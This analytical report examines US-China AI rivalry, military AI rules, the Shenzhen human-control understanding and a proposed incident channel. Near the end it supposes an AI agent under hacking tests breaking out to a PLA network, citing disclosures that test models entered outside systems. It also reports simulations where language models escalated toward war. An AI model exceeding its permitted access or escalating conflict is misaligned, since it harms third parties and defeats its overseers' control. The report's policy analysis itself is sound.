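The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper, and he regards it as largely a Western story. According to his account, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a race for lasting dominance assumes that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI could reach such a point, so the dispute is over whether Beijing is trying to get there first.

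Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI in Eric Schmidt's office, shares Chan's view that the two countries want different things. According to a summary of her argument by ServerNews, a Russian technology site, she says China wants AI to revive a slowing economy. In 2024 China used five times as many industrial robots as the United States. She thinks China is unlikely to stake everything on AGI because the risk is too high, but accepts that the two countries compete in chips and military AI.

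Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes the middle position that Chinese developers are racing, but along "other axes of progress". It attributes this to Beijing's priorities and to constraints on the industry. If Beijing prefers factory robots to AGI, more chips would not change its aims much, but if it talks about factories because it is short of chips, it could start racing for AGI once it had enough.

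Chinese leaders' statements support both readings. Xi told the Politburo in 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2024 he called technology the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition. In April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, but the official summary of that meeting also includes an instruction to focus on applications.

Some Chinese companies are more explicit about pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's main goal. The state's AI fund invested in DeepSeek even though DeepSeek's founder puts AGI ahead of short-term profit.

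Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, told a conference in Malaysia that China would never let any country dominate AI, according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). Gao is not an official, but his remark describes a plausible Chinese goal. A government that only wants to prevent American dominance can accept a tie, unlike one that wants dominance itself. The two would look much the same to Washington for years, since both goals require China to catch up.

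Beijing's decision to hold back most shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips is the best evidence about its priorities, and it fits a long competition better than a sprint. A government trying to reach AGI as fast as possible would have let the chips in. Beijing seems to have cared more about building its own chip industry, although it may also have counted on smuggled and rented chips to keep its developers supplied.

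In military AI, the two countries' aims clearly conflict. Both armed forces are preparing for a war over Taiwan, in which one side's success would be the other's defeat. Horowitz rejects the term "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity. The comparison suits office software, but it works less well for Fury and its Chinese counterparts, which could end up fighting each other.

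### Mutually assured deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that the United States and China each use fear of the other to justify weaker AI rules. Officials in each country conclude that an extra month of speed protects the nation more than a safety rule would. One country drops the rule, the other does the same, and both end up less safe.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, says this reasoning depends on three assumptions:

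- **A lasting lead.** Speed is worth the risk only if the rival can't quickly catch up. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.
- **Costly rules.** Regulation must slow developers enough to matter. Abiri thinks that clear rules often help companies by reducing legal uncertainty.
- **A safer country.** The lead must protect the country more than weak safeguards endanger it. Abiri expects the opposite, because dangerous capabilities also spread to criminals and rivals.

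His first objection is persuasive. The longest-lasting American lead is in chips, and it comes from suppliers such as TSMC and from export controls, not from loose rules on AI models. Some rules would slow developers a great deal, such as a ban on training larger models, but a month of testing before release slows them only a little.

American officials often make the argument that Abiri describes. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to adopt European-style rules. In its advice to the White House that year, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and argued that US state laws on AI could undermine national security.

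The clearest example came in May 2026, when Trump put off signing an order on model testing because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China. The version he signed in June cut the maximum government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and Trump's adviser David Sacks had also lobbied against the earlier draft as a burden on business. Fear of China gives companies a patriotic argument for something they would want anyway, so the effect of that fear alone is hard to measure.

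The order still gave the government a larger role than before. Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials because it could find and exploit software flaws, and that month the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. Security fears can therefore lead to tighter rules as well as looser ones. The administration still prefers voluntary arrangements. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the administration presented its accord with AI companies in September, Vice President JD Vance praised its choice to work with them instead of regulating them.

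The Chinese half of Abiri's argument is weaker. His main example is the 2023 rules for generative AI, whose final version dropped the draft's plan for blanket licensing and its unrealistic demand that all content be true. The law professor Angela Zhang also thinks lenient rules give Chinese companies a short-term advantage. But the filing system that remained works much like a licence for public chatbots, and Beijing has since added labelling rules and higher fines. Abiri calls the Chinese evidence circumstantial, because Beijing does not publish its internal debates. Chinese officials accuse the United States of seeking technological hegemony, but usually to argue for self-reliance and access to technology, not for weaker safety rules.

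### Why both governments refused to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also argued that more guardrails could make the United States lose its lead over China (NDTV Profit, *'Traitors, Beware'*).

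This only partly fits the prediction that a racing government will give up caution for speed. Trump also called the danger "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. A leader who does not believe in a risk has no reason to slow down, even without a rival. Rivalry with China matters more in the decisions of officials who accept the risk but still refuse to slow down.

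China also rejected a slowdown, though it voiced concern that others could use AI against its political system and infrastructure. Its Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of "fearmongering". His proposal was a poor test of whether China would accept mutual restraint, because he also wanted to keep the best chips and chipmaking machines from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, speaking to NPR, asked what safety cooperation would look like for a country the United States was denying advanced computing. Nobody made China an equal offer, though it might have refused that too.

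### What simulated crises can show

Governments rarely face a military crisis, so researchers use simulations to study how AI might affect one. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked language models whether to order a military intervention. The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Each question described one of five crises and included seven facts, such as the chance of victory, public support and expected deaths. Each fact had two possible values, which gave 128 versions of each crisis and 640 in all. Chupilkin ran every version 100 times, for 64,000 answers on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely intervene).

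| Crisis | Average score | Answers above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Invading a country suspected of rebuilding banned weapons | 32.7 | 18.0% |
| Bombing to protect civilians in an uprising | 35.5 | 20.1% |
| Invading a neighbour that wants to join a rival alliance | 32.7 | 18.9% |
| Invading a self-governing island that the country claims | 30.4 | 14.8% |
| Defending such an island against a neighbouring power | 43.4 | 32.2% |

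The fourth crisis closely resembles a war over Taiwan from China's side, and the fifth resembles one from America's. Across all five crises, strong public support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. International condemnation, the most important drawback, lowered it by almost 10 points. A closing window of opportunity had little effect.

Other models gave very different answers. GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company, averaged only 2.1, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39.1. Claude's score fell when the chance of victory rose, which makes little sense as strategy. A closing window affected both models' scores more than GPT-4o mini's. A researcher could therefore reach opposite conclusions about AI and war by choosing a different model. All these models are also now old.

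In earlier simulations, some of them with human players, models often escalated, and Chupilkin adds that they were less predictable than people.

These results are weak evidence about what Washington or Beijing would do, partly because decisions in a simulation don't kill anyone. Governments also argue over intelligence for days and watch how the other side responds, while Chupilkin's models answered a single question about an opponent who never replied. Models learn from what people have written about wars, which may overrepresent crises that ended in war. The experiments are more useful as a warning to armies that replacing one model with another in a decision-support system could change its advice on going to war, even if the facts stayed the same.

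Real disputes offer a little evidence of restraint. Trump and Xi met within days of the new American limits on renting chips abroad, and Beijing has so far not carried out the retaliation it threatened. But that was a trade dispute, so it is weak evidence of how either government would behave during fighting at sea near Taiwan.

### Drones, models, chips and command software

The evidence fits a race much better in some fields than in others.

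| Field | Fit with a race | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Strong | Each government has openly answered the other's restrictions |
| Drones | Moderate | The Pentagon reacted to China, but no Chinese reaction is known |
| Frontier models | Moderate | Developers compete hard, but Beijing has put chip independence ahead of speed |
| Command software | Weak | Each military has its own reasons to want it |

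**Chips.** Lee says both countries have the same goal, which is to make sure the other cannot control a technology they depend on. But much of the effort goes into slowing the rival down, and domestic politics also plays a part. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the November limits to divisions inside the Trump administration. Some apparent Chinese advances may be bargaining tactics. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* reports that Chinese companies and regulators announced a series of them just before a call between Trump and Xi in September 2025. Huawei promised huge systems but lacked the memory chips for them. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans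 in charge of military AI* (2026).

A sharp rise in Chinese drone contracts after the Pentagon published its request in April 2026 would strengthen the case for a two-sided race. Without newer contract data, it is just as plausible that the Chinese buildup follows a plan the PLA made years ago.

American developers of frontier models would race one another even if China had no AI industry. Beijing would look more like a competitor in the same race if it let in large numbers of Nvidia chips for its leading laboratories, or concentrated state money on one AGI developer. Xu says Beijing has not chosen such a developer.

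Both militaries had reasons to pursue command software that didn't depend on a rival having it. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone footage and intercepted messages than its analysts could study. The PLA wants decision-support tools partly to make up for inexperienced officers. But command software is also where the Pentagon has most openly put speed ahead of caution. In his January memo, Hegseth ranked slowness as a greater danger than imperfectly aligned AI. A Chinese commander who believed that American software could choose targets within seconds would have good reason to want something equally fast.

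## Limits on military AI and the talks between Washington and Beijing

Rules requiring human control of weapons could ease the pressure on each army to match the other's speed, but only if each side had reason to believe the other followed them. Washington and Beijing both say they want human control, but they mean different things by it, and neither can check what the other does.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

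The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. Its original purpose, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, was to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. Such attacks could come from coding errors, lost communications or enemy hacking.

Under the 2023 version, a new autonomous weapon goes through roughly these steps:

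1. **Design.** Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The weapon must keep to the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions.
2. **First review.** Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins.
3. **Testing.** The developer has to show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
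4. **Second review.** Senior officials must approve it again before units receive it, and military lawyers check that its use would be legal.

Some weapons are exempt from the two senior reviews. These include systems that attack only targets an operator has picked, and supervised systems that defend a ship or base against a sudden missile attack. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. Legislative text on the Emerging Technology Observatory website requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

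Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive also doesn't specify how much human judgment is "appropriate". Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into an area 20 kilometres across for one hour, with orders to destroy any air-defence radar they find. The commander has chosen the area, the time and the type of target, but the drones select each radar. That might be appropriate over open sea but reckless next to a civilian airport. The directive leaves that decision to the reviewers and the commander. Some flexibility makes sense, because a ship under missile attack has no time for a person to approve every shot. But a Chinese officer cannot tell from the directive what American drones would be allowed to do.

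A Senate committee tried in June to make the phrase more precise in the annual defence authorisation bill, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's own testing office would check the weapons, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Congress had apparently not finished the bill in early December, judging by Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

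### Was the directive revised in 2026?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. If the Pentagon met the deadline, it does not appear to have published the update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

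The memorandum gives some idea of the likely direction. It calls for AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. A system would meet that definition if a person watched it on a screen and could press a stop button, even if that person had not approved any attack.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. The doctrine also foresees a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries the Bloomberg report. The doctrine adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official replied that a human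 is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the doctrine's account of a possible future.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance on AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials in charge of 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes its October findings. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the 2021 principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are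 a small sample and some were at an early stage, but these officials had little reason to make their own work look bad.

### China's narrow definition

China has called for limits on autonomous weapons for years. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the same talks it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

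- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes at any point in its mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of the target or the circumstances;
- it learns on its own and develops in ways that people did not expect.

A weapon with all five traits would be nearly as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy, and it is hard to see why any army would want one. A swarm that finds and attacks targets on its own would count as acceptable if an officer could call it back and it could tell soldiers from civilians. Most of the 50 drones in the earlier example would be acceptable. China could therefore sign a ban on unacceptable weapons without giving up anything the PLA is known to be developing.

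The American definition is much wider than China's. It covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own, but the United States only requires these weapons to be reviewed and bans none of them. China proposes a ban, but almost no weapons meet its definition.

Outsiders know almost nothing about how the PLA approves its own weapons. It has published no counterpart to Directive 3000.09 that names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon or the tests it must pass. Such rules may well exist, since the Communist Party insists on its command over the army and its leaders therefore have a reason to distrust weapons that act without orders. Outsiders can't infer much from the weapons either. Chinese firms have advertised some systems as autonomous, but Brookings (2020) found it difficult to judge how sophisticated they were.

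American and Chinese experts also use different terms when they discuss military AI. Chinese experts have begun to explain what they mean by "meaningful human control", a term that their American counterparts do not use, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing, who have met since 2019 to discuss AI and security, wrote parallel American and Chinese lists of definitions, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. Britain, an American ally, uses "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

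### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first official US-Chinese talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts with a list of shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*.

The two governments did agree on one subject. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had made the same promise in 2022, so it gave up nothing. Four months before the agreement, The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) had argued that the earlier US promise made the idea awkward for Beijing, which would seem to be accepting Washington's terms. Xi agreed anyway, after what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls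 a year of grinding diplomacy.

The 2024 sentence covers only the decision itself. AI may still sort warning data, estimate how many missiles are coming and recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to decide, and whose only information comes from software, has only limited control over the decision.

High-level talks resumed in September 2026. Before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. At the summit, the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI, with a round due by November, and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported.

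On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries' civilian tests cover different dangers, so each might learn something from the other. Each would also have to decide how much to reveal, because a good test of a model's hacking skill also shows how to build that skill.

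Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Neither government seems to have put the understanding in a written statement, and by late November neither had explained how it would work or who would monitor it, TechRadar noted.

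### The two governments' accounts

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next round by November | A dialogue on AI, next round in November |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| Testing before release (10 November) | Bessent expects an exchange of good practice | No known equivalent |
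| Military decisions (19 November) | Humans always involved, and no autonomy for major actions | AI should stay under human control, with no mention of armed forces |

The September accounts differ only in what they call AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides would now call it "super intelligence". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), published the same day, uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

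The November accounts differ in substance. Bessent described an agreement about war, whereas Xinhua's account reads as a Chinese proposal. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is close to what China had already said in September about AI in general.

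Bessent's own wording is also inconsistent. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", and later in the interview of "no major military operation" starting without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved each time a drone fired, while under the second a general could order an offensive and leave every target to software. The second is much easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's April doctrine, and a government that wanted more freedom to decide later would choose it.

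The November round of the dialogue probably did not take place as a separate session. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due, and neither government appears to have announced a session since. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the leaders' conversation there as the round. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

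### How the incident channel might work

An American company testing how well an AI agent can hack could accidentally give it internet access through a wrong setting, and the agent could then break into a supply server on the network of the PLA command that faces Taiwan. This is plausible because several American developers disclosed in 2026 that models under test had entered outside systems. Chinese officers who discovered the intrusion during a tense week might mistake it for the start of an American attack.

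With a working channel, the company would tell the US government, which would alert Beijing. A useful alert would include when the agent got in, which addresses it used and whether the company had stopped it. Chinese technicians could compare this with their own records, and the PLA could delay any response while they did.

This could go wrong in several places:

- **The company may not know.** An agent can act for days before anyone reads its logs, and a company that fears lawsuits may wait before it tells the government.
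- **Washington may not want to say.** An alert tells Beijing that one of its military networks has a hole, and American spies may be using the same hole.
- **Beijing may not believe it.** A government whose spies had been caught would also call it an accident. Technical details that the PLA can check would help more than assurances.
- **Nobody may answer.** After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.
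- **The agent may belong to neither side.** Bessent described alerts about each country's own models. If criminals in a third country ran a downloaded Chinese model, Beijing would know no more about it than Washington.

Two gaps in the agreement make these failures more likely. Berkowitz noted that it is unclear which incidents are serious enough for the channel, and EconoTimes noted that nobody has said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent and He are economic officials, so if their staff run the channel, a warning about a command network would have to pass through two bureaucracies before it reached a Chinese general. The separate military crisis line would be better for such a warning if the PLA answered it.

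### Do these steps build confidence?

Erica Lonergan, a specialist in cyber conflict, argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the September measures should be judged as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, since they restrain neither country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. Requiring little of either government is an advantage for building confidence, because neither has to fall behind to take part. Lonergan also sees a shared interest, since both governments fear how AI could affect decisions about nuclear weapons, although Beijing worries about the security of the Party as well.

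In a close Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or if their warning systems detected unidentified objects. Unlike that agreement, the AI channel so far does not specify what must be reported. Until the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, each will be tempted to report only incidents caused by the other.

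In a Brookings article paired with one by a Chinese author, the American author Sisson separates steps that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from steps that limit the damage if one happens. The Shenzhen understanding belongs to the first group and the incident channel to the second. Sisson acknowledges that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely any given kind of AI crisis is, which makes it hard to decide what to regulate first. This uncertainty is a reason to start with the channel, because it could help in a crisis that nobody predicted.

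Her Chinese counterpart, Xiao, is less hopeful. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* says that any confidence-building on AI requires both countries to move beyond the security dilemma. That condition is too strict. Washington and Moscow signed their 1971 agreement while still deep in that dilemma, because neither wanted an accidental war. Xiao's point applies better to limits on weapons, where a country that complies while its rival cheats ends up weaker.

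The Council on Foreign Relations regards China's record of keeping arms control commitments as poor and notes that Beijing has long refused substantive ones with Washington, which is another reason for caution. That record matters less for a communication channel, because the United States would lose little if China did not use it and would be able to tell.

### Why software limits are hard to verify

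Two drones can look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval before attacking. The difference may be a single setting, and after an inspection a unit could change it in minutes. Inspectors could ask to read the code, but this would show them how to jam or deceive the drone, and it would not prove that thousands of other drones were running the same code. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, also see AI as hard to control, and suggest practical steps now that would give later agreements a better chance.

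A promise to keep humans involved is also likely to be hardest to keep when it matters most. American and Chinese scholars have both suggested that combat could become too fast for people to follow, according to CNAS (2021). A losing commander would then have a strong reason to switch the drones to operate without human control, and the other side couldn't tell until the drones began to react faster than a person can.

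Commitments about things that people can see from outside are easier to check. The table gives some examples.

| Commitment | What the rival could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a monthly test call on the incident channel | Whether someone answers, and how fast | Whether a real warning would reach commanders |
| Keep uncrewed ships and aircraft a set distance from crewed ones | Every encounter, by radar and video | Whether a person or software was steering |
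| Announce large swarm exercises in advance | The exercise, by satellite and radar | Tests in simulation |
| Carry no nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles | Vehicles and bases, if inspectors have access | Anything at sites they cannot visit |
| Publish the rules for approving autonomous weapons | Whether the rules exist and what they require | Whether units obey them |

The distance rule is probably the most practical, because the two defence ministries already signed voluntary rules in 2014 for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and either side would notice a violation at once. It would also address a likely cause of a crisis, such as a drone colliding with a crewed fighter near Taiwan. Publishing approval rules would require almost no change from the United States, which has published its own since 2012. Publication by the PLA would be more informative because it would be a bigger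 step.

None of these measures would stop either country from building autonomous weapons. The 2024 nuclear statement, like a limit on drone software, is hard to verify, because no one outside a command bunker can see whether a person or a machine makes the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is still more credible than a software limit, because neither leader would want to hand that decision to a machine, whatever the other did.

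### The UN decision in Geneva

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

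China's 2022 paper is more favourable to a treaty than the American position is, but only for the narrow category of weapons it defines as unacceptable. Which weapons a rule covers will therefore matter more than whether it is binding. A binding ban on weapons that nobody can stop once activated would not affect either country's drone programmes, but even a voluntary rule that a person must approve each human target would affect both.

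The conference decides by consensus, so Washington, Beijing or Moscow can each block a text. That makes a strict treaty unlikely by 2028. The drafting could still force China to define its five features in detail, and the United States to say how much human judgment it considers appropriate.
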